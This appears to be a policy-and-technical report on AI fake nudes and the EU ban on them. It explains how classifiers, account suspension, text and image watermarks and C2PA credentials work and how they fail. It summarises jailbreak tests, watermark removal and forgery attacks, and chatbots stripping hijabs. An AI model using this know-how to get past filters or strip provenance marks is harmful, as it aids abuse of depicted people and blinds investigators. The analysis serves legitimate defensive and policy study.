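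The filters that check prompts and finished pictures are usually classifiers, separate programs that sort material into allowed and forbidden. A prompt classifier takes little computing power, but it may let through a harmless-sounding instruction to change somebody's outfit. An output classifier is harder to fool with a disguised request. Both produce a score, and the provider decides how high it must be to trigger a block. Lowering that threshold catches more abuse but also refuses more lawful requests. Reducing both missed abuse and wrongful refusals requires a better classifier.

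The last layer of safeguards limits access. A provider can require an account, restrict the editing of uploaded photographs of people, or suspend users after repeated attempts at abuse. Suspension matters because someone whose request fails can try again. If a filter blocks 95% of abusive requests and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten different wordings has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider suspends the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 14%.

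But suspension also penalizes innocent users. If the same filter wrongly blocks 1% of lawful requests, about 8% of users who make a hundred lawful requests will reach three blocks and lose their accounts. A provider could have a person review each case first, but employees would then have to read customers' prompts.

### What tests of safeguards have found

The most useful published figures are for text rather than images. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that Anthropic built to stop its model Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and made the model almost a quarter more expensive to run.

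That is a good result, but determined people did better than the automated attacks. Four participants got past every level of a public challenge that Anthropic ran afterwards. Fake nudes may also be harder to filter accurately than instructions for making a nerve agent, which hardly anyone lawfully needs.

Evidence about image safeguards in 2026 is less precise. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block prompts for pictures of a person naked or having sex, but that users can get round the blocks. Köver cites an October report by Ars Technica in which researchers said the companies' new models were easy to trick into making nudes. This shows that the filters fail, but not how often they do so with ordinary users, who don't try as hard as researchers to get round them.

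A filter that works as designed can also miss a harm that its designers left out. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests by the Guardian in which several chatbots removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. The chatbots often treated the head covering as styling. Such a picture may be a serious violation for a woman who never appears in public without a headscarf, but the EU ban would not cover it because hair is not on its list of intimate parts.

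### Why most blocked requests are lawful

When abuse is rare, even an accurate filter blocks more lawful requests than abusive ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of lawful ones will stop 950 abusive requests and 99,990 lawful ones, or about 105 lawful requests for every abusive one.

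The earlier example of a filter blocked eleven lawful requests for every abusive one, with the same 1% error rate. The main difference is that abuse was ten times as common there. In general, if a share r of requests is abusive, and the filter catches a share d of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, then the abusive share of all blocked requests is

d · r / (d · r + f · (1 − r))

In the new example, only 0.94% of blocked requests are abusive, so more than 99 of every 100 are lawful. Catching every abusive request would barely change that figure, because the filter would still block 99,990 lawful ones. To block only as many lawful requests as abusive ones, it would have to wrongly block fewer than one lawful request in 10,000. At the 0.38% rate that Sharma and colleagues measured for their text filters, it would still block about 38,000 lawful requests.

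Using two filters helps in one direction only. If both have the same error rates as before and make their mistakes independently, the results depend on how the provider combines them:

| Arrangement | Abusive requests blocked | Abusive requests missed | Lawful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 950 | 50 | about 100,000 |
| Two filters, either can block | about 998 | about 2 | about 199,000 |
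| Two filters, both must agree | about 903 | about 97 | about 1,000 |

Requiring two filters to agree before blocking a request seems worthwhile, since the provider would miss 47 more abusive requests but avoid blocking 99,000 lawful ones. The gain would be smaller with real filters because they make many of the same mistakes. For example, if one filter misclassifies a bathing-suit photograph, the other often will too.

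A filter can be accurate enough for refusing requests but far too inaccurate for accusing anyone, because the harm from false alarms depends on what the provider does next. A user who is wrongly refused loses a minute and can try another wording. But if the provider reported every blocked user to the police, almost all the people it reported would be innocent.

The average error rate also doesn't show who is wrongly refused most often. A nudity filter will hardly ever block a request for a picture of a bridge, so its mistakes fall mostly on people with lawful reasons to depict bodies. A designer of breast cancer leaflets may be refused half the time on a service whose overall error rate is 1%, and might reasonably conclude that the tool is useless.

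### Abusers who use other systems

The points above apply to people who use a system with safeguards. The case for prevention also assumes that abusers have no easy alternative, and open-weight models are the most obvious reason to doubt that assumption.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

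Even if the safeguards on a new closed model work perfectly, on these figures an abuser may have to wait only three to seven months for an open-weight model with the same dangerous capability. The delay is useful if other people can use it to prepare. Software companies, for example, can repair the flaws that a more capable model would help attackers find.

Defenders get no such time with fake nudes, which can be made without the most capable models of 2026, or even of 2024. Open-weight image models that can produce them have been available for years, and nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. A potential victim also could not use a few months' delay to protect herself, short of removing every photograph of herself from the internet.

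The ban therefore cannot delay this harm, but it can make the abuse less convenient. As Köver describes, customers of a typical nudification site sign up with an email address, upload an ordinary portrait and get the first few pictures free. Someone who wants to do the same with an open-weight model has to find a suitable one, install it on a fairly powerful computer and probably add a component that someone else has trained on nude images. Plenty of people can manage this, but a schoolboy acting on impulse may not bother. If Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues are right that most abusers are casual, the inconvenience could prevent a large share of the abuse.

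But it lasts only until someone else installs the model for him. Anyone can put an open-weight model on a server, build a simple website around it and charge for pictures. The EU ban plainly covers such a business, but the business can move abroad or reappear under a new name. Its suppliers and advertisers are easier to find. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of them on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification app next to a politician's biography or portrait. A gateway page generates nothing itself, so a ban on AI systems does not obviously apply to it. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They would also require app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

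Cutting sites off from card payments and search results seems the most promising way to make the ban effective against small sites. A site without them loses many of its casual customers, even if its operator never pays a fine. This approach would do little about people who run a model on their own computers.

### Open-source developers and the final text

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, supported the ban but feared its effect on open-source developers. In its April brief, *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that nobody can guarantee that users will never get round a safeguard. If developers were liable for every conceivable misuse, publishing a model would be an enormous risk. According to Köver's summary, the rules would probably cripple free research and leave the market to the few large corporations that already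 dominate it.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann therefore wanted the ban to cover only systems without adequate safeguards, and to exempt systems whose safeguards people could bypass only with considerable effort. They thought that anyone who removed the protections from a published model and built an application on it should be liable instead of the original developer.

Lawmakers accepted much of this. The original developer is protected if users must make a significant technical modification to get the forbidden output. The allowance for open-source releases when people report misuse also matters, because a company running its own service can fix a filter for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope people switch to it.

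Alexandersson points out that the AI Act's usual exception for open-source software does not apply to the practices banned in Article 5. He thinks the ban can cover somebody who adapts an open-weight model for undressing people and offers the finished system. He finds it less clear whether the ban covers publishing the weights alone, because it applies to AI systems and a file of parameters is only one component of a system.

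Köver reports that a deliberately modified open model counts as a new development, for which the person who modified it is liable. The new paragraphs of Article 5 do not state this rule explicitly. The AI Act does say that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, can take on the original provider's responsibilities. The outcome should often be similar for fake nudes, since someone who removes a model's safeguards and offers the result to others is providing a system that lacks them.

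The ban's effect now depends largely on how regulators interpret "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs surely qualifies. Adding a small file that someone else has trained also changes what the model can do, but it takes only a few minutes and no expertise. If regulators count adding such a file as significant, the ban will hardly affect developers who publish models whose protections almost anyone can remove. If they don't, developers will have to make the model itself bad at drawing naked bodies, because filters on a server are not included when the weights are published. Even that may not be enough, since an added file can teach the model what the developer left out.

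## How watermarks and signed metadata work

When safeguards fail, a watermark or signed provenance metadata may still help investigators trace the output.

### A hidden pattern in word choices

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is not. The choice between the two likely words rarely matters to readers, and a text watermark uses many such choices to leave a pattern.

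The simplest scheme to follow is the "green list", which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. The provider keeps a secret key, which is a long number. Before each new token, the software takes three steps:

1. It calculates a number from the key and the preceding token or tokens. The number looks random, but the same inputs always produce the same number.
2. It uses that number to put a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
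3. It raises the probability of the green tokens and then picks one at random as usual.

The lists change at every step, so no word is always green. Suppose the software doubles the weight of green tokens. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely at first and only "grey" is green, the chance of "grey" rises from 50% to 67%.

The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It rebuilds each list and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the score is

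z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation. If each word is one token and γ is 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

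The same 65% share in a text of 25 words gives a z-score of only 1.5, which roughly one in 15 unmarked texts would reach. The z-score rises with the square root of the length, so a text must be four times as long to score twice as high. With 65% green words, it takes about 180 words to reach a z-score of 4.

As with a filter, the provider chooses the threshold. At a threshold of 2.3, the detector wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts as watermarked. Raising the threshold to 3.1 reduces this to about 0.1%.

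Instead of looking for a watermark, a detector could rerun the model and check whether its predictions match the text. Sean Goedecke explains that this would work badly because people are far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark, and because running every model on every suspicious text would cost too much. Commercial AI detectors such as Pangram don't have the watermark key, so they look for phrasing typical of AI.

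### SynthID-Text and its relatives

A green list changes the model's probabilities, so a strong one can make the model choose a slightly worse word. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, by the French AI company Mistral, describes an alternative that leaves the probabilities alone and replaces only the source of randomness. It compares this to generating coin flips from a secret number. The flips look fair, but anyone who knows the number can reproduce them. An ordinary coin would match 12 of these flips in a row only about once in 4,000 tries.

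SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, embeds a watermark by choosing each token through a small knockout tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1. The software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, and breaks ties at random. It then repeats the process with new scores until one token remains.

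One round with two candidates shows why the average probabilities stay the same. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance, and "grey" scores 1 while "overcast" scores 0. "Grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its chance is 75%. When the scores are reversed, its chance is 25%. Both cases are equally common, so "grey" still appears half the time overall. But when ties are included, the winning word has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in unmarked text, and the detector looks for this excess.

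Google tested whether the watermark made answers worse by watermarking some of its Gemini chatbot's responses and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses with and without it. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy research institute, says the test covered almost 20 million responses. According to Anthropic, Google found no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the watermark does not bother users, but the ratings do not measure how reliably a detector finds it.

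If a watermark's key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, users who send the same request may keep getting the same answer. Mistral deals with this by choosing among several hidden sets of keys for each request. OpenAI's method, textGrain, leaves part of each choice to ordinary chance. Its first author, Xiang Li, gave a simplified example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview with Fan Xiaoli (2026) for a Chinese science newspaper. Half of the keys give "warm" a 70% chance and the other half give it 30%, so the average is still 50% and no key completely determines the choice. OpenAI limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use.

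### Text with little room for a watermark

Watermarks are harder to detect reliably in short texts, which contain few word choices. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) uses a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could easily be swapped for others. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in ordinary text. Ordinary text would match at least seven by chance about 3.5% of the time, which is far too often to justify accusing anyone.

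Factual text leaves the model little choice of words, even when the text is long. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica". *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) similarly treats a watermark on "To be, or not to be" as meaningless when the model was asked for Shakespeare's most famous saying.

In a one-round tournament, the signal nearly disappears when one word is very likely. If "Mathematica" has a 99% probability, a rival word wins only about 2% of the time even when it has the better score. The winning word therefore scores 1 in about 50.5% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected in unmarked text. A detector would need about 160,000 such words to reach a z of 4, compared with 256 if every choice were split evenly between two words. SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each word by running several rounds, but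 it still needs places where more than one word is plausible.

Proofreading leaves a weak signal because the AI system chooses only a few of the words. Suppose somebody writes 200 words and a system with a green-list watermark changes ten of them. Even if all ten new words are green, the other 190 will contain about 95 green words by chance, for a total of 105 and a z-score of only 0.7. An AI translation carries a much stronger mark because the model chooses every word.

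Code has to be exact, so a watermark can change little besides comments and other arbitrary wording. Mistral does not mark source code at all, according to *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (Cornelißen, 2026). These limits seriously weaken accountability, because malicious software is code and a fraudulent message may be only 50 words long, which leaves little text to mark.

OpenAI's detector finds its text watermark more often in longer passages. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of watermarked responses at 256 tokens with a stricter target of 0.1%, and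 says its method outperformed SynthID-Text and OpenAI's textGrain in the same test. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. An independent comparison would be more useful than either company's ranking of its own product.

### Images, sound and video

Images have much more room for a watermark than text because software can slightly alter every pixel. In a simple scheme, the key determines whether to make each pixel a little brighter or a little darker. The detector goes through the pixels, adds the brightness of those that the key marks as brighter and subtracts the rest. The natural light and dark areas mostly cancel out, while the small changes add up. If the software changes each of N pixels by an amount a, and brightness normally varies by σ, the expected score is

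z = a√N / σ

For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, √N is 512. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and σ is 50, changing each pixel by one step gives a z of about 10. People would hardly notice the change, but the signal is far stronger than in the 200-word text.

A fixed pattern stops lining up with the key when somebody crops or resizes the picture. Developers therefore often train two neural networks together, an embedder that adds the watermark and a detector that looks for it. During training, they crop, compress and recolour the marked pictures before the detector checks them. Visible changes and missed watermarks are both penalised, so training produces a pattern that people can't easily see but the detector can usually find.

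A provider can also add the pattern during generation. Many image models start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The provider can hide a keyed pattern in the starting noise, and the detector can work backwards from the picture to estimate that noise. Another method adjusts the last part of the model so that every picture it produces is marked. This is useful for open-weight models, because a user can delete a separate embedder but has to alter the model to remove a mark built into it.

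Audio and video watermarks use the same approaches. An audio embedder can hide small changes beneath louder sounds. A video embedder can spread its signal across frames so that a short clip still contains some of it.

### Signed records attached to files

C2PA, short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, develops the open standard behind Content Credentials. A credential has several parts:

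1. Statements about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved.
2. A hash, a short string that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash.
3. A digital signature covering the statements and the hash. The signer makes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.
4. A certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms whose public key it is.

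The checking software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer on a trust list of accepted authorities. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a programme that assesses certificate authorities and tools that make or read credentials.

The trust list is essential because anybody can create a certificate in a newspaper's name and sign a file with it, and the hash and signature would both pass verification. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking tool, therefore distinguishes "valid" records from "trusted" ones, and both from invalid and missing ones.

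A valid signature proves that somebody with the signing key vouched for the statements and that nobody has altered the signed content since. With a trusted certificate, it also shows who the signer was. It doesn't prove that the statements are true. A camera could also correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake, and the credential would be accurate even though the picture was misleading.

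If somebody edits the file in a compatible program, the program can add a new record that refers to the old one, building up a history. A screenshot doesn't copy these records. It may still contain a watermark, but a watermark usually holds much less information, so companies often use both watermarks and signed metadata.

### Claude's marks

Anthropic announced its marking scheme in August 2026. Its text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and Claude models launched since 2 August have supported it from the start. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists many older models, though the watermark may be unreliable on some of them if customers change the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

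The watermark applies worldwide, including when businesses use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. When Claude creates a supported type of file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, Anthropic also attaches a Content Credential.

Anyone can check a file's credential with a free tool. The text detector is available only to eligible organisations, including regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and to some companies that need it to meet their own legal duties. Someone who receives a threatening letter and suspects that Claude wrote it would have to ask one of these organisations for help.

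Anthropic says neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. The credentials on files contain no identifying information either, so an investigator would still need a user log to find out who generated the content.

In August, The Next Web (2026) criticised Anthropic for publishing no figures on false positives or missed marks. Without them, a teacher or editor can't judge how far to trust a detection.

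Raschka wondered why Anthropic did not limit the watermark to users in the EU, whose law prompted it. A reader replied that Anthropic cannot know where a text will end up. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit marking by region.

### How other companies mark their output

OpenAI has limited its default text marking to the EU, while Google and Mistral have made other choices:

| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Marks on other output | Who can check text |
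|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models worldwide | Content Credentials on supported files | Eligible organisations |
| Google | Gemini output | SynthID on most images, audio and video | No public tool |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU; elsewhere, only if API customers choose it | SynthID and Content Credentials on images; SynthID on audio | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
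| Mistral | Output of its Vibe assistant; for API customers, only if they choose it | Content Credentials on supported files; a watermark in generated speech | Anyone |

Google has the longest record of watermarking, having marked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every. Google also uses SynthID on most of its AI-generated images, audio and video, according to Information Age. Google's public checking tool doesn't accept pasted text, according to the proofreading company Vappingo.

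OpenAI watermarks images and audio with Google's technology and text with its own. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced the image watermarks in May and added audio in July. The text watermark followed in October.

Businesses that build products on OpenAI's or Mistral's models through an API can leave the text watermark off. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that some customers may prefer their own marking system. Customers who run Mistral's software on their own machines have to set up their own watermark keys and signing certificates. An investigator therefore can't assume that all text from a provider's models carries the provider's mark.

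Anthropic and Google use related methods to watermark text, but Anthropic's key cannot reveal Google's watermark, so someone who finds a suspicious text may have to check with one company after another. Content Credentials are easier to check because any compatible tool can read them, whichever company signed the file.

Mistral lets anyone check text for a watermark on a public web page. This helps readers, but someone trying to remove a watermark can use the page to test whether their edits have worked. OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because it might miss watermarks or give false positives, though anyone can use its image and audio checker.

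The companies' file records also differ in how much detail they include. OpenAI's tool can show which model made an image and when, if that information is available. Mistral's records include the signer and the time but, as Cornelißen notes, leave out the user, the prompt and the model's name. The time can help a provider search its logs even when the record does not identify the user.

### Interpreting a detected or missing mark

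Detecting a mark shows that a particular company's system was probably involved, but not how much of the work it did. Bologa gives the example of an analyst who spends a week on research in her second language and then asks an AI system to make the prose sound natural. The system may choose every word of the final version, and the watermark will be as strong as if she had done no work. Mistral warns that its detector may flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it.

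A marked picture isn't necessarily fake, because someone may have used AI only to brighten a genuine photograph. OpenAI tells users of its checker not to infer the prompt, the account or the individual creator from the result.

Content without a watermark or signed metadata may still be AI-generated. Text may have come from another company's system, an older model or a business that did not turn marking on. It may also be too short to contain a clear signal, or somebody may have rewritten it. A picture may have lost its signed metadata when somebody converted the file.

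Suppose AI wrote half of a large pile of essays, but only a fifth of the AI essays carry the watermark that a school can check. The detector finds 80% of marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of all others. A flagged essay is then about 94% likely to be AI-written. If AI wrote only 2% of the pile, that figure falls to about 25%, for the same reason that filters block mostly lawful requests when abuse is rare. In the original pile, an unflagged essay is still about 46% likely to be AI-written, only slightly less than the 50% before the check.

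## How well marks survive editing, removal and forgery

The case for punishing abuse afterwards depends on a mark surviving until somebody examines the output. A platform or an ordinary edit may destroy the mark by accident, somebody may remove it on purpose, or somebody may forge it on content the marked system never produced. The output may also never have been marked, because the user ran an open-weight model with marking switched off. Each of these four failures needs its own measurements, since a watermark that survives almost any accident can still fail against a deliberate attack.

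### What platforms do with signed records

Content Credentials are easily lost through screenshots and file conversion. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) note in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* that the credentials also disappear when somebody uploads the file to a service that discards data it doesn't recognise.

The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight large social platforms, and all eight stripped the record that marked it as AI-generated, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and it put the notice in the description, where most viewers would not see it.

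Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a broader test on 21 September. They asked ten popular generators for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files, 15 of which carried a machine-readable sign of AI origin. They posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and downloaded what they could a day later. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read. Google's tool looks for the SynthID watermark, which is part of the picture itself, so a platform can't discard it along with the metadata.

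A platform could still read the record before deleting it and label the post. The platforms in this test labelled 36 of 59 uploads. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had found a lower rate in October 2025, when five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes how Indicator repeated its own test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos.

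| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |

Instagram seems to have improved a lot, but the two tests used different generators and the second was small. Both were also easy for the platforms, because the files came unedited, straight from the generator.

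Platforms miss some AI content because companies record its origin in different places, and platforms don't look in all of them. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, gives the example of pictures from Meta AI, which carry the information in a metadata field that IPTC designed for photographs. Instagram recognised some of these pictures, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Other misses are harder to excuse, such as YouTube's failure to label videos from Grok and OpenAI that carried verifiable C2PA records, which YouTube says it reads. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

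Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts by ordinary users, mostly on subjects such as war and elections, and examined 500 of them closely. The platform had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes they identified, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

A missing label hinders an investigator less than a missing record does. A platform could strip the record from the public copy, which may protect the creator's privacy, and keep the original for the police. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA is an industry project, not a government or international standard, so a platform that discards the record is not violating the standard in any legal sense.

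Even a mark that survives is useless if nobody can read it. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 providers of AI tools and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the provider's own generator.

### Ordinary editing of pictures

Bistroń and Piotrowski explain that compression and blurring weaken a watermark's hidden signal, whereas cropping and rotation may leave it strong but move it away from where the detector expects it. AI editing software draws a new picture that resembles the old one, and the watermark may or may not carry over.

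In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested how well eight published watermark designs survive AI editing. All eight hide a pattern in the noise from which an image model starts. Lee and Cho used five editing methods to make five kinds of change, such as swapping an object or altering the style, to pictures based on 100 captions. None of the edits was aimed at the watermark. They then applied seven distortions to each edited picture, one at a time, including JPEG compression, blurring and changes in brightness. The detectors were set to flag about 1% of unmarked pictures.

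| Watermark | Detected after an AI edit | Detected after an AI edit and one further distortion (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover the five editing methods. Tree-Ring, an influential design from 2023, does badly, but half of the designs come through almost untouched. The edits were not trivial either. On a standard scale of visual difference, where identical pictures score 0, the average edit scored between 0.19 and 0.28. (These were changes that the user had asked for, so they don't count as lost quality.)

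Editing can weaken a watermark even when the detection rate stays at 100%. Lee and Cho applied a sequence of edits and measured the gap between the detector's scores for marked and unmarked pictures. After the first edit, the gap had shrunk to between 56% and 70% of its original size in the six designs where they could measure it properly. Most of those designs started with a wide enough margin that the detector still found every mark. Tree-Ring started with less, and after five edits its detection rate had fallen from 98% to 6%. Providers can widen the margin by making the watermark stronger, which worked in both designs where Lee and Cho tried it, but a stronger watermark changes the picture more.

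The seven distortions did not include cropping or rotation, which are known weaknesses. Cropping is also among the most common edits people make before sharing a picture. Bistroń and Piotrowski cite tests by ZoDiac's developers in which rotating the picture defeated all but one of the watermarks. EBU Spotlight, a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Meta told Reuters its commercial watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping may destroy it.

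A watermark that holds more information can be easier to damage. Bistroń and Piotrowski tested messages of 64 to 16,384 bits in designs that divide the picture into a grid and store one piece of the message in each block. A longer message needs smaller blocks, which compression damages more easily and a slight shift is enough to misalign. Further training of the detector did not solve this problem in these designs, because the damage occurs before the detector receives the picture. An account number needs far fewer bits than the longest messages tested, since 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. A watermark that identifies an account is therefore much more practical than one that holds a full description of the picture's history.

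### Edited and paraphrased text

Text watermarks are more fragile. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate fell from about 80% for unedited 200-token passages to 17% after 25% of the words had changed.

Changing a quarter of the words removes much more than a quarter of the evidence, because the detector scores each word together with the words before it. When somebody changes a word, the detector also loses the evidence from the next few words, even if those are unchanged. If each green list depends on one preceding word and a quarter of the words change at random, a word still counts as evidence only if both it and its predecessor are unchanged. This is true of 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the words. If the list depends on four preceding words, the share is 0.75 to the fifth power, or 24%. The 200-word text with a z-score of 4.2 in the earlier example would drop to about 2.4 in the first case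 and 1.0 in the second. With a threshold of 2.3, the detector would catch the first text about half the time and usually miss the second.

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested whether a watermark in AI text survives rewriting by a second AI system. They had Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, answer five prompts, and marked the answers using an open-source version of SynthID-Text. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each answer, which produced ten rewritten versions. The detector found the mark in four of the five originals but in none of the rewritten versions.

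This result fits with OpenAI's, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the test used only five prompts and the original answers barely passed. The four detected originals scored between 0.5201 and 0.5267, against a threshold of 0.52. One paraphrase reached 0.5176, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught it. That threshold would be acceptable only if few human-written texts also scored above it, and the test did not include any. Google's own detector and settings might do better.

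An older study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), was more optimistic. It found that, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, a watermark was still detectable after an average of 800 tokens, even when people had thoroughly paraphrased the text. People who paraphrase tend to leave some of the original phrases intact, and a long text can contain enough of them to reveal the watermark. The two findings are compatible, since 800 tokens is four times the length of OpenAI's shorter passages. A watermark may therefore survive paraphrasing in a report but not in an email.

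Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely but that replacing every word will. It also says that text rewritten so thoroughly is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is fair if a person rewrote it, but text rewritten by another AI system is still AI-generated, even though it has lost Claude's watermark and may have gained another company's. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* more bluntly calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

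### Deliberate removal

Visible marks are the easiest to remove. OpenAI's video generator Sora put a moving logo on its videos, and within weeks free online services were removing it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* concludes that removing the logo takes neither technical skill nor money.

Hidden watermarks are harder to remove, but their survival under ordinary editing is a poor guide to how well they resist deliberate removal. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, tested some of the same designs as Lee and Cho. They measured the chance that the detector scores a marked picture higher than an unmarked one, which is 1.0 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. After a removal attack from earlier research, this chance was below 0.1 for four designs, including Gaussian Shading and ZoDiac, which had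 survived at least 98% of Lee and Cho's AI edits. The attacker did not need access to the image model or knowledge of how the watermark worked.

A score below 0.1 means that the attacked pictures looked less marked than pictures that had never had a watermark, so Zhu and colleagues built a detector that also treats unusually low scores as suspicious. They also vary the watermark according to what each picture shows, so that an attacker learns less from any one example. In their tests, the new design held up against three removal attacks and three forgery attacks.

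Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report similar progress in *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection*. Their watermark depends on a secret key that the provider issues to each user, and its ownership checks were correct 98.43% of the time on average across 12 attacks. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the people who designed the defence also chose the attacks, and Gaussian Shading also looked robust at first.

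### Why no watermark can resist every attacker

A theoretical result in *Watermarks in the Sand* gives reason to doubt that any watermark design will prevent removal. As Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) summarise it in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, an attacker with enough power can make any strong watermark undetectable while keeping the quality of the content.

The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether an altered version is as good as the original. It also assumes that he can make random changes that often preserve the quality and can, over time, lead him to a wide range of other good versions. He does not need the secret key or any knowledge of the watermark.

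The argument relies on the fact that a useful detector must rarely flag unmarked content. Suppose there are a million equally good pictures of a cat on a sofa. If the detector's false positive rate is 1%, it can treat only about 10,000 of them as marked. An attacker who can move freely among the million will therefore almost certainly end up at one the detector doesn't flag. Hiding the pattern more cleverly doesn't help, because the marked pictures are still a small minority.

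The two assumptions are hard to meet. A person can judge whether a picture still looks good but would struggle to check thousands of small changes, and a program that judges quality makes mistakes. Some content also has few good alternatives to move to. A correct line of code may have only one or two equivalents, although that also leaves little room for a watermark. Even when both assumptions hold, the proof doesn't guarantee that removal will be quick or take few resources.

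Lee and Cho also cite a narrower proof, which shows that an attacker can remove any watermark that changes a picture only slightly.

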